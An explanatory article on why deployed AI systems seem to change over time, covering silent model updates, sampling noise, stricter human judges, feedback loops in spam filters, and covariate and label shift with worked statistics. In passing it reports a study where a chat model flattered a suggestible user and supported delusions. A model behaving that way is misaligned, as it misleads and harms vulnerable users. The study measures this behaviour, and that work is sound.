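# Why the behaviour of deployed AI models changes over time: distribution shift, feedback loops and indirect manipulation

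## What can change in a deployed model, and what can cause it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as an e-mail into a spam score or a question into a written answer. Developers train a model by running it on many examples and altering its adjustable numbers, called weights, step by step until the outputs come close to the right answers. They then deploy the model, and people begin to use it on new inputs. Developers usually test a model before deploying it, but a model that passes can still behave differently a year later, even though nobody decided to change it. The world that supplies its inputs may have changed, its own outputs may have altered the data it later receives, or outsiders may have shaped that data on purpose.

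### From a training sample to a deployed system

Training uses a finite sample of examples, each an input $x$ with its right answer $y$. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ assigns a penalty to each output of the model $f$. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training lowers the average penalty on the sample. The developer cares about the expected penalty over $P$, the whole distribution from which the sample came, but nobody can observe $P$ directly. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023) explains that the sample average therefore serves as a proxy. It is a good proxy only if the model has learned patterns that hold outside the sample. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats the search for such patterns as the fundamental problem of machine learning.

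A model that generalises well still does so only to data from $P$. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes a fixed distribution as the field's conventional assumption, and one that real deployments often violate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, notes that most tests at launch take place in controlled settings that cannot account for the dynamics of real use. Audits have a similar limit, according to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), because they describe the system at one point in time. Sometimes the training data differ from the data in use from the beginning, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists biased collection among the reasons. A model trained on such data does worse in use than in its tests even if nothing has changed since launch.

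Users rarely deal with a model on its own. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) observed in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that developers increasingly get their best results from systems with several interacting components. A deployed system's behaviour depends on the model's weights, its instructions, its stored memory, the documents it retrieves and the inputs it receives. In a language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, everything on that list except the weights typically arrives as text, which engineers call the context.

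In retrieval, software searches a document collection or the web for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the context before the model answers. Stored memory consists of notes that the system saves during one session and loads into later ones, such as a note that the user is vegetarian. Both can change the answers of a fixed model, meaning one whose weights stay the same after deployment. For example, if someone edits a web page in May, the model may answer a question about it differently in June.

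Weights also change, mostly when developers retrain the model on data gathered since they deployed the last version. Some systems do this continuously, in small steps. For language models, the new data often include people's opinions of earlier answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers usually train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Developers decide to retrain, but much of what the retrained model does depends on the data.

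### Behaviour and performance

The behaviour of a system at time $t$ is the outputs it gives on the inputs it receives at that time. Its performance is how good those outputs are, which the expected loss measures:

$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution of inputs and correct answers at time $t$, and a lower $R_t$ means better performance. Identifying a change also requires a baseline. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists the training distribution, a reference dataset and a validated period of operation as possible baselines. The choice of baseline can determine whether there is a change to report.

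Behaviour can change while performance stays the same. Suppose a spam filter misses 5 percent of spam and wrongly blocks 5 percent of legitimate mail. When 40 percent of the mail is spam, the filter blocks 41 percent of all messages (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05). If the spam share rises to 80 percent, it blocks 77 percent. A user would notice the difference, but the filter still misjudges 5 percent of messages, so $R_t$ under the simple loss has not changed.

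A filter's error rate can also change while its outputs stay the same. In this example, a tenth of the mail is a newsletter that readers want and the filter lets through. A year later, the newsletter arrives in the same quantity and the filter still passes every copy, but readers have tired of it, so the error rate has risen from 5 to 15 percent.

In the formula, a change can occur in the incoming data ($P_t$), in the system that processes them ($f$, which here includes the weights, instructions, memory and retrieved documents), or in the standard by which people judge the result (the loss and the rule for what counts as a right answer). Suppose that the error rate was 5 percent at launch and is 8 percent now, and that the original system, which the operator has kept, misjudges 12 percent of today's mail. Then the change in the data added 7 percentage points to the error rate, and the updates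 since launch removed 4. Nobody could split the 3-point increase this way without the original system.

The standard is the easiest of these to overlook. In the example of rising spam, performance stayed constant because both kinds of mistake counted equally. Fawcett argued in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that blocking an honest message is usually far worse than letting spam through, and in one calculation gave it about ten times the weight. With that weighting, the same doubling of the spam share cuts the average weighted error per message from 0.32 to 0.14, because there is less honest mail to block by mistake.

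The error rate depends just as much on the rule for what counts as a right answer. In *The War Against Spam*, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen counted as spam anything the user does not want. Fawcett used a narrower definition: unsolicited commercial mail from someone the recipient does not know. The tiresome newsletter has become spam under Google's rule, but under Fawcett's it is still legitimate if the readers once signed up for it, so the filter's error rate is still 5 percent. People also disagree at any one moment about gray mail, which *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) defines as messages that one user could reasonably call spam and another good. A different group of judges can therefore produce a different error rate from identical outputs.

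### Three causes

Changes in the same part of a system can have different causes. Fybish and Susnjak divide shifts in data into exogenous ones, which arise outside the model and largely independently of it, and endogenous ones, which result from its deployment. For example, a hospital's patients may change because the population is ageing, which is exogenous, or because the hospital's system for sorting patients by urgency affects who turns up and when, which is endogenous. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) distinguish unintentional causes of disruption from intentional actions. Together, these distinctions give three causes.

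- **Change in the world.** The data would have changed in the same way if nobody had deployed the model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may do poorly on cases of long COVID.
- **The model's own influence.** The data changed because the model was in use, though nobody was trying to obtain outputs that the operator did not intend. Researchers call the influence of a prediction on the things it is about performativity. Where the altered data return to the model, as inputs or as training examples, there is a feedback loop.
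- **Deliberate shaping by others.** Someone outside the operator's organisation shapes the data in order to change what the system does. This is indirect manipulation if it happens without access to the weights, the training code or the operator's instructions.

Nolte and colleagues point out that a model's outputs can shift the distribution of its inputs even when nobody updates the model. In their example, viewers' tastes in film change in response to what a recommendation system suggests. By contrast, *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, mentions feedback loops only for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It deals with manipulation by unauthorised third parties in a separate paragraph. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027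 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III.

### One spam filter, three causes

A spam filter is a useful example because all three causes visibly affect it. Suppose a filter has learned from old mail that the name of a medicine next to the word "order" is a strong sign of spam. Pharmacies then start a new service that reminds customers to order repeat prescriptions, and the filter blocks some of the reminders. The pharmacies would have sent the same reminders if the filter did not exist. New products change spam as well. Fawcett recalled that in April 2003 sellers sent a large amount of spam advertising decks of "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards. The campaign soon died down, and few of its distinctive terms remained of much use for predicting spam.

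Gmail's spam filter influences the data it is later trained on. Somanchi (2015), a product manager at Google, told Gmail users on the company's blog that each click on "Report spam" or "Not spam" also trains the filter. But the filter has already decided which messages people see in their inbox, and users mostly report its mistakes, so the operator has to guess the labels of unreported messages. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a new scam get through and 300 recipients report it. If the operator counts unreported copies as legitimate, the next training set will contain 300 copies labelled spam and 700 labelled legitimate, and the retrained filter will tend to let the scam through. Taylor and colleagues described this danger for any new campaign that fewer than half of its recipients report, and said that Google used several heuristics for choosing training messages to try to reduce this danger.

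The spam folder has the opposite problem. Many users rarely open it, so a wrongly blocked newsletter may never be corrected. It then enters the training data as spam only because the filter classified it that way. This loop depends on how the operator collects labels. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023) states that this kind of loop does not exist if an example and its label enter the training data independently of the model's decision. An operator could meet this condition by asking volunteers to label a random sample of all their mail, regardless of folder.

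Senders can also make a filter miss more spam by changing their messages, even though the filter's weights stay the same. Fawcett reported that as filters began to scan for words such as "viagra", spammers inserted punctuation into them or split them with invisible formatting code, and the text still looked normal enough to a human reader. Two decades later the methods were similar. Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) lists invisible characters, stuffing with harmless keywords, and homoglyphs (lookalike characters). Google responded by replacing the component of Gmail's filter that turns text into numbers, so the spammers' changes to the inputs led to a change in the system.

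The causes also combine, so a failure may have no single cause. Senders who rewrite messages to evade a filter do so deliberately, but they are responding to the filter, and every improvement in it gives them a new reason to adapt. Suppose that a delivery company begins to e-mail its customers about parcels (the world changes), that swindlers copy its notices closely enough to pass the filter (deliberate shaping), and that annoyed recipients report real and fake notices alike. Those reports become labels, and the next version of the filter blocks the company's real notices. An engineer who looks only at the last step will find bad labels and blame the retraining, which is correct but incomplete. The labels would not have been bad without the swindlers, and the swindlers had no notices to copy until the company began sending them.

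### What "gradual" can mean

People often describe these changes as gradual, which can refer to the cause, the effect or only the discovery. One can be gradual without the others. A slow cause can have a sudden effect. Suppose a filter sends every message with a score of 0.90 or more to the spam folder, and a newsletter's score rises from 0.85 by 0.01 a month as its wording changes. Readers notice nothing for four months, and in the fifth the whole newsletter goes to spam. The error rate can also climb slowly after a sudden change, as when one spammer finds a new trick overnight and others take months to copy it. Even within spam, some causes develop much faster than others. Taylor and colleagues contrasted the slow evolution of spammers' general methods with phishing campaigns (fraudulent messages that imitate a bank, for instance), whose source and content can change by the hour.

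How quickly people discover a change depends on when they learn the right answers. Rao and colleagues report that in deployed systems these answers often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. If a filter starts to block a bank's letters on a Monday, customers will find the missing letters one by one over the following weeks, as they happen to look. The bank's chart of complaints will show a slow rise, although the filter changed in a single day.

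## Whether the model changed at all: silent updates, random variation and changing judges

Users often complain that a language model has slowly got worse. In some cases the provider has replaced the model without changing its name. In others the model has given a bad answer by chance, as it could have on the day it was released. In others still, the answers are as good as before but people expect more. Complaints can rise slowly in all these cases, even though no model is changing gradually.

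### Silent updates

Providers usually offer a hosted language model under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-4-0613, refers to a single version, or snapshot, that the provider promises not to change. An undated name, or alias, refers to whichever version the provider currently prefers. When the provider points an alias at a newer version, any product that uses the alias may start to give different answers, even though its developers changed nothing. An unannounced switch of this kind is called a silent update.

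In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. The models also wrote programs for 50 easy exercises from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The site's automatic checker accepted 52 percent of GPT-4's programs in March and 10 percent in June. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

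Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), objected that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version did the divisions needed to check. The programming test was also flawed, because the checker could not run code with the formatting marks that the June version added.

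In a revised version of their paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested both primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. Always giving the same answer would score 50 percent on an evenly mixed test, so the 84 percent is hard to explain that way. But Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with factors below 30, so the numbers they tested may have been harder. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also stripped the extra text from the programs, and the share that passed then rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June.

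Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's behaviour from its capability, meaning what it can do when given a suitable prompt. The 2023 results are good evidence of changed behaviour but much weaker evidence of lost capability. In June, for example, GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason step by step about the prime numbers, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4. Some scores rose for equally superficial reasons. When GPT-4 had to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, its score went from 1.2 to 37.8 percent, partly because the surrounding software could not read the format of its March answers. On a medical exam its accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers were different, as the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

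*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared results from August and October 2025 for the same alias, gpt-5-chat-latest. In each of 14 conversations, another language model played a suggestible user for 20 turns. GPT-5 graded the replies for bad behaviour, such as flattery or support for delusions, and for good behaviour, such as disagreement or a suggestion to seek help. In August the bad behaviour outweighed the good by about ten to one, and by October the balance had reversed.

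Fourteen conversations are a small sample, but an alias for the older GPT-4o got roughly the same results on both dates, so a change in the test itself is unlikely to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is an update, since according to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. Kirgis and colleagues also found nearly twice as much bad behaviour from GPT-4o through the API, the interface for programmers, as through the ChatGPT website. A tester who used the API on one date and the website on another could therefore mistake this difference for a change in the model.

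Providers can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces complaints about its Claude models in August and September 2025 to bugs in the software that runs them. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that to 16 percent in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third could discard the most probable next word. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same faulty server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

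Anthropic's tests missed the problem. The company blames noisy evaluations and the model's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Such faults are also easy to miss in an average. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of tasks on the right servers and 50 percent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points if 16 percent do.

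Several separate changes can look like one slow decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant in spring 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it explained to users in the product. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. The changes affected different users in different weeks, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration. The API was unaffected, so a tester who used only the API would have found nothing wrong.

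A single abrupt change can look like gradual drift when scores are compared across pairs of days. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to score 40 actions of US presidents from −5 to +5. He then calculated how much the scores differed between days separated by different intervals. For Mistral's chatbot, the average difference rose steadily from 0.67 to about 1.0 points as the interval grew, as it would under slow drift. But the daily scores show a single drop on day 15, when Mistral moved the account to a new version of its product. The average difference rose because a larger share of the pairs straddled that drop at longer intervals. Only one of the 29 pairs one day apart straddles it, compared with half of the pairs ten days apart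 and all pairs at least 16 days apart.

Vasilyev also found that two Claude models answered differently for several days and then returned to normal, with no notice in the interface. Someone who compared only the first and last days of the month would have missed both episodes.

### Random variation

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and software then draws one at random. A different draw early in an answer can change everything after it. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable fragment. Answers can still vary, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the rounding can depend on the order of the operations. That order may depend on which other requests the server is processing. When two fragments are almost equally probable,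 a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, the number of different answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. In 30 runs, that would be about seven different texts from gpt-4o-mini and three from llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. These figures count any difference in wording, even where the meaning is the same. Small changes to the prompt, such as synonyms, raised the temperature 0 figure for gpt-4o-mini from 0.24 to 0.57.

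Multiple-choice answers can be compared without accounting for differences in wording. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same long opinion survey twice each. Between the two runs, the March version's answers differed on 2.8 percent of the questions and the June version's on 7.0 percent. Answers from the two versions differed from each other on 27 percent, far more than chance would explain.

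With only a few runs, it is much harder to tell a real change from chance. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran each of 25 programming prompts three to five times on several Claude models. For some prompts, the answer passed every check in one run and failed in another. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure. This is weak evidence, because chance could easily produce the same result. If a model gets each function right nine times out of ten, the probability of a pass followed by a failure is 9 percent (0.9 × 0.1), so it would happen about twice among 25 prompts.

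### How large a difference counts as change

Suppose a tester puts $n$ questions to a model on each of two dates, and the model's true success rate is $p$ both times. The two scores will still differ a little. In about 95 percent of such comparisons, the difference will be smaller than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a success rate of 80 percent and 100 questions, the threshold is 11 percentage points, so a fall from 80 to 72 percent would not show that the model had changed. With 1,000 questions the threshold is 3.5 points. For the 50 exercises in the LeetCode test, it is 18 or 19 points. GPT-4's fall from 52 to 10 percent is far larger than that. The rise from 52 to 70 percent after the clean-up is just short of the threshold, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-4 had become a better programmer.

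A tester who uses the same questions both times can do better by counting those whose result changed. If the model is the same, each changed result is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The gap between the two counts should then rarely exceed 1.96 times the square root of their total. If 12 of 100 results change, 10 new wrong answers and 2 new right ones would count as a decline, but 9 and 3 would not. Under either rule, about one comparison in twenty gives a false alarm when the model is unchanged, so an operator who tests it every week should expect two or three a year.

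Measuring the noise is safer than assuming it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, then compares different models. In his experiments with two small models, most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge that graded their answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

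### Changing judges

People's standards can change too, and asking more questions does not correct for that. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the largest study of this effect. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and then vote for one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. They learn the models' names only after voting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu kept only the votes in which both models were fixed, either as dated snapshots or as models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

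Their main calculation fits a straight line to the votes on each pair:

$$\text{BothBad}_{i} = \alpha_p + \beta\, t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$ is "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, $t_i$ is the number of months since May 2023, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. Each pair $p$ has its own starting level $\alpha_p$, so differences in quality between pairs do not affect the slope $\beta$, which measures only how verdicts on the same pair change over time. The slope was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, while the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1 percent. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both years, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

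Most pairs were on the site only briefly. The typical vote was on a pair with about two months of data, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was smaller, at 1.10 points a month.

The ranking of the models did not follow this trend. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 points in total. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. (It had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.) If voters had become careless, or if only the stronger models had deteriorated, this share should have fallen as well. It could have stayed flat, however, if both models in each pair had deteriorated equally or if visitors had started to ask harder questions. The researchers therefore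 repeated the calculation on narrower sets of votes and with adjustments:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
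| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Answer length is a rough check on how the operator ran a model, since a new instruction or output limit would usually change the length. The last three rows show that existing voters became harsher and that newcomers were harsher from the start, so a change in who votes cannot explain the whole rise. The effect was also slow, since voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model.

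The public log contains no text of prompts or answers, so the adjustment for difficulty relies on labels that a language model assigned. A group of frequently repeated prompts comes closest to a fixed set of questions, but the rise there was 1.61 points with a standard error of 0.96, which is too uncertain to be conclusive. The log also identifies voters by network address, which several people may share. The evidence that judges became harsher is still strong, but the reason is less clear. Better models may have raised expectations, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest, but the average strength of the models on the site rose almost steadily over time, so the data cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over those months. Voters may also have learned to read more closely. The data end in August 2024 and do not cover standards since then.

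Rising user standards can make models seem worse, but they can also hide real improvement. Across all models on the site, 19.4 percent of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023. Developers who train on user votes have a related problem, because a "bad" label from 2024 reflects a stricter standard than one from 2023.

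An operator can correct for changes in judges' standards by including unchanged reference models in the comparison and tracking how verdicts on them change. If rejections of a product rise by 6 points while rejections of the reference models rise by 5, only 1 point needs another explanation. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on 18 fixed models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in standards from comparisons that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and afterwards only three did.

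Saved answers are a stricter reference, because they fix the questions too. If people today reject more of last year's answers than people did last year, the difference must come from the judging, because the answers are the same. AI judges need the same check. Kaplan argues that a judge's constant biases largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison, unless the judge can't detect any of the change. But a provider can silently update a judge that testers call through an alias, so they should use a dated version, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

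### The minimum evidence for a change

To show that a deployed system has changed, a tester needs its answers to the same questions on two dates, with the same wording, order, interface and settings. The tester also needs a repeat run on one of those dates to measure random variation, and a judge who grades the old and new answers together without knowing which are which.

Suppose an operator asks 500 questions at launch and saves the answers, and the judges pass 400 of them, or 80 percent. Six months later the operator asks the same questions again, and the judges pass 350 of the new answers, or 70 percent. The same judges then regrade the saved answers and pass only 380, or 76 percent. Stricter judging therefore accounts for 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 points are a net loss of 30 questions. Say 40 questions went from pass to fail and 10 went from fail to pass. The net loss of 30 is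 well above the threshold of about 14 (1.96 × √50), so the system has changed as well.

A claim that nothing changed needs similar care. With 13 losses and 12 gains, the operator could rule out only a change of more than about 2 points in either direction, and only for the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful, and its answers to other questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew.

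Showing that a change was gradual requires tests on several dates between the first and the last, since two dates alone would give the same result if the model had changed in a single step. Outsiders can also rarely tell whether a change came from new weights, new instructions or a faulty server because, as Chishti and colleagues point out, this would require information that providers seldom publish. Because these tests repeat the same questions, they cannot show whether users have begun to ask different ones. To detect that, operators need statistical tests on the incoming data.

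## Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

If a system still answers the same questions as well as it did at launch, and the judges have not become stricter, worse results must come from a change in the data. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues use the term dataset shift for any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. An ageing patient population, a flu epidemic and a new treatment are all examples, but they harm a fixed model in different ways and need different corrections.

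### The two factorisations

The probability of meeting an input $x$ together with an outcome $y$ factorises in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

In a clinic, $x$ could be a patient's symptoms and $y$ whether the patient has pneumonia. Then $P(x)$ is how often patients arrive with a given set of symptoms, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely patients with those symptoms are to have pneumonia. $P(y)$ is how common pneumonia is, and $P(x\mid y)$ is how often each set of symptoms occurs among patients with or without it. Both equations always hold, but the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between the training distribution $P_0$ and the distribution in use, $P_t$.

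| Kind | What changes | What stays constant | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | The mix of patients changes |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | A disease becomes more common in winter |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$, in the strict definition | A new treatment changes how a disease progresses |

The examples follow *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for tracking shifts in health data. The paper also uses the strict definition of concept shift, in which $P(y\mid x)$ changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Other definitions require only that $P(y\mid x)$ changes.

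Which factor is likely to stay constant depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) links covariate shift to predicting effects from causes, and label shift to predicting causes from effects. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk for someone with given habits. Predicting pneumonia from coughing, by contrast, means predicting a cause from its effect. An outbreak adds cases, but people with pneumonia cough as much as before.

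During that outbreak, however, a coughing patient is more likely to have pneumonia, so label shift changes $P(y\mid x)$ as well. Unlike in concept shift, the new label frequencies fully determine this change, which makes it possible to correct. The term concept shift is clearest when kept for changes in $P(y\mid x)$ that new label frequencies do not explain.

### Covariate shift: when unusual inputs become common

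A model that had learned $P(y\mid x)$ exactly would not need to change under covariate shift, as Storkey points out. Its average error could still rise or fall with the share of difficult cases, but no other model would do better. Real models only approximate $P(y\mid x)$, and the approximation is usually worst where they had few training examples.

Suppose a disease affects 1 percent of people at age 40, 4 percent at 60 and 16 percent at 80. A developer fits a straight line to records in which nearly everyone is between 40 and 60. The line passes close to the true risk at those ages, but at 80 it gives about 7 percent, less than half the true figure. This hardly affects the average error while 80-year-olds are rare. If the clinic starts to treat many of them, the average error rises, even though the risk at each age is the same as before. A more flexible model could follow the curve, but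 with so few 80-year-olds in the records, its estimate for them could be far off in either direction.

The standard correction is importance weighting, which gives each training example a weight according to how much more common its input has become:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_t(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

Because $P(y\mid x)$ is constant, multiplying $P_0(x,y)$ by $w(x)$ gives exactly $P_t(x,y)$. The expected loss on the new data is therefore a weighted average over the old data:

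$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The operator needs new inputs to estimate the weights, but not their outcomes. One common method is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the training data contains equal numbers of both and the classifier gives an input an 80 percent chance of being new, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

For example, say 90 percent of the patients in the old data are under 60, and a model misdiagnoses 4 percent of them and 20 percent of the older patients. Its overall error rate is 5.6 percent. If half of the new patients are 60 or older, each younger patient in the old data gets a weight of 0.56 (0.5/0.9) and each older one a weight of 5 (0.5/0.1). The weighted error rate is 12 percent, which will be the model's error rate on the new patients if the rate within each age group stays the same.

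Developers can also retrain the model to minimise the weighted loss. In the straight-line example, the new line would fit 80-year-olds better and 40-year-olds worse. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. In a later chapter of the same book, Kanamori and Shimodaira show that fitting an overly simple model without weights gives biased results on the new inputs, and that weighting removes the bias as the amount of data grows. Storkey replies that the gain is computational, because a richer model could fit both age groups without weights.

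Large neural networks are often that rich, so weighting can have little effect on them. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that importance weights influence a deep network early in training, but that this influence fades as training continues if the network can separate the training examples by class. This is probably because once the network classifies every example correctly, all the losses are close to zero, and multiplying them by different weights changes little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication that varied the class ratios in an image dataset, reached a similar conclusion. The fading effect is a problem for retraining, but developers can still use weighting to estimate a network's error on held-out data.

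### No overlap and exploding weights

Importance weighting fails if the new data contain inputs that could not occur in the old data. If the clinic opens a children's ward and the old records contain only adults, $P_0(x)$ is zero for every child and the weight is undefined. Reweighting the adult records cannot show how well the model will perform on children.

When the overlap is thin but not zero, the weights exist but a few of them become huge. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

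$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. With 1,000 patients in the old data, of whom 100 are over 60, the weights in the example above give an effective sample size of 360. If only 10 were over 60, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. One more misdiagnosis among those 10 would raise the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points.

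Weights become extreme much faster when inputs have many features. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, worked out a case in which $d$ independent, normally distributed features each move by $\lambda$ standard deviations. The effective share of the sample is then $e^{-d\lambda^2}$. If each feature moves by half a standard deviation, this share is 78 percent with one feature, 8 percent with ten and 0.7 percent with twenty. In their simulation, decision trees trained with the exact weights did worse as the number of shifted features grew, even though the outcome depended on only one feature.

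Features unrelated to the outcome can therefore distort the correction. If the clinic redesigns its forms, weights based on the scanned forms will change even though the patients have not. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first train a network to condense each input into a few numbers that predict the outcome, then calculate the weights from those numbers. On six datasets, this method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. However, the condensed version may leave out something that matters, and then its relation to the outcome may not stay constant.

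Operators can also cap the weights, which is called clipping, or raise them all to a power below 1. Both methods make the result more stable but less representative of the new data. In the example with ten older patients, capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample size from about 40 to 287. However, the older patients then make up only a sixth of the total weight instead of half, so the estimated error rate is 6.7 percent, although the true rate is 12 percent.

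The weight of a sequence, such as the actions of a language-model agent, is the product of one ratio for each step. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a mild mismatch at each step grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the steps are independent and each alone would leave 90 percent of the sample effective, 50 steps leave about half a percent. Developers face this problem when they use logs from one version of an agent to predict how the next will behave.

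### Label shift: when outcomes become rarer or more common

Suppose a fixed model flags 90 percent of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of those who do not (its specificity). Under label shift both rates stay constant, because ill patients look the same as before and so do healthy ones. The share of patients with the disease, its prevalence, falls from 10 to 2 percent. Out of 10,000 patients, the model then gives these results:

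| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Ill and missed | 100 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 450 | 490 |
| Healthy and cleared | 8,550 | 9,310 |
| Precision | 66.7% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

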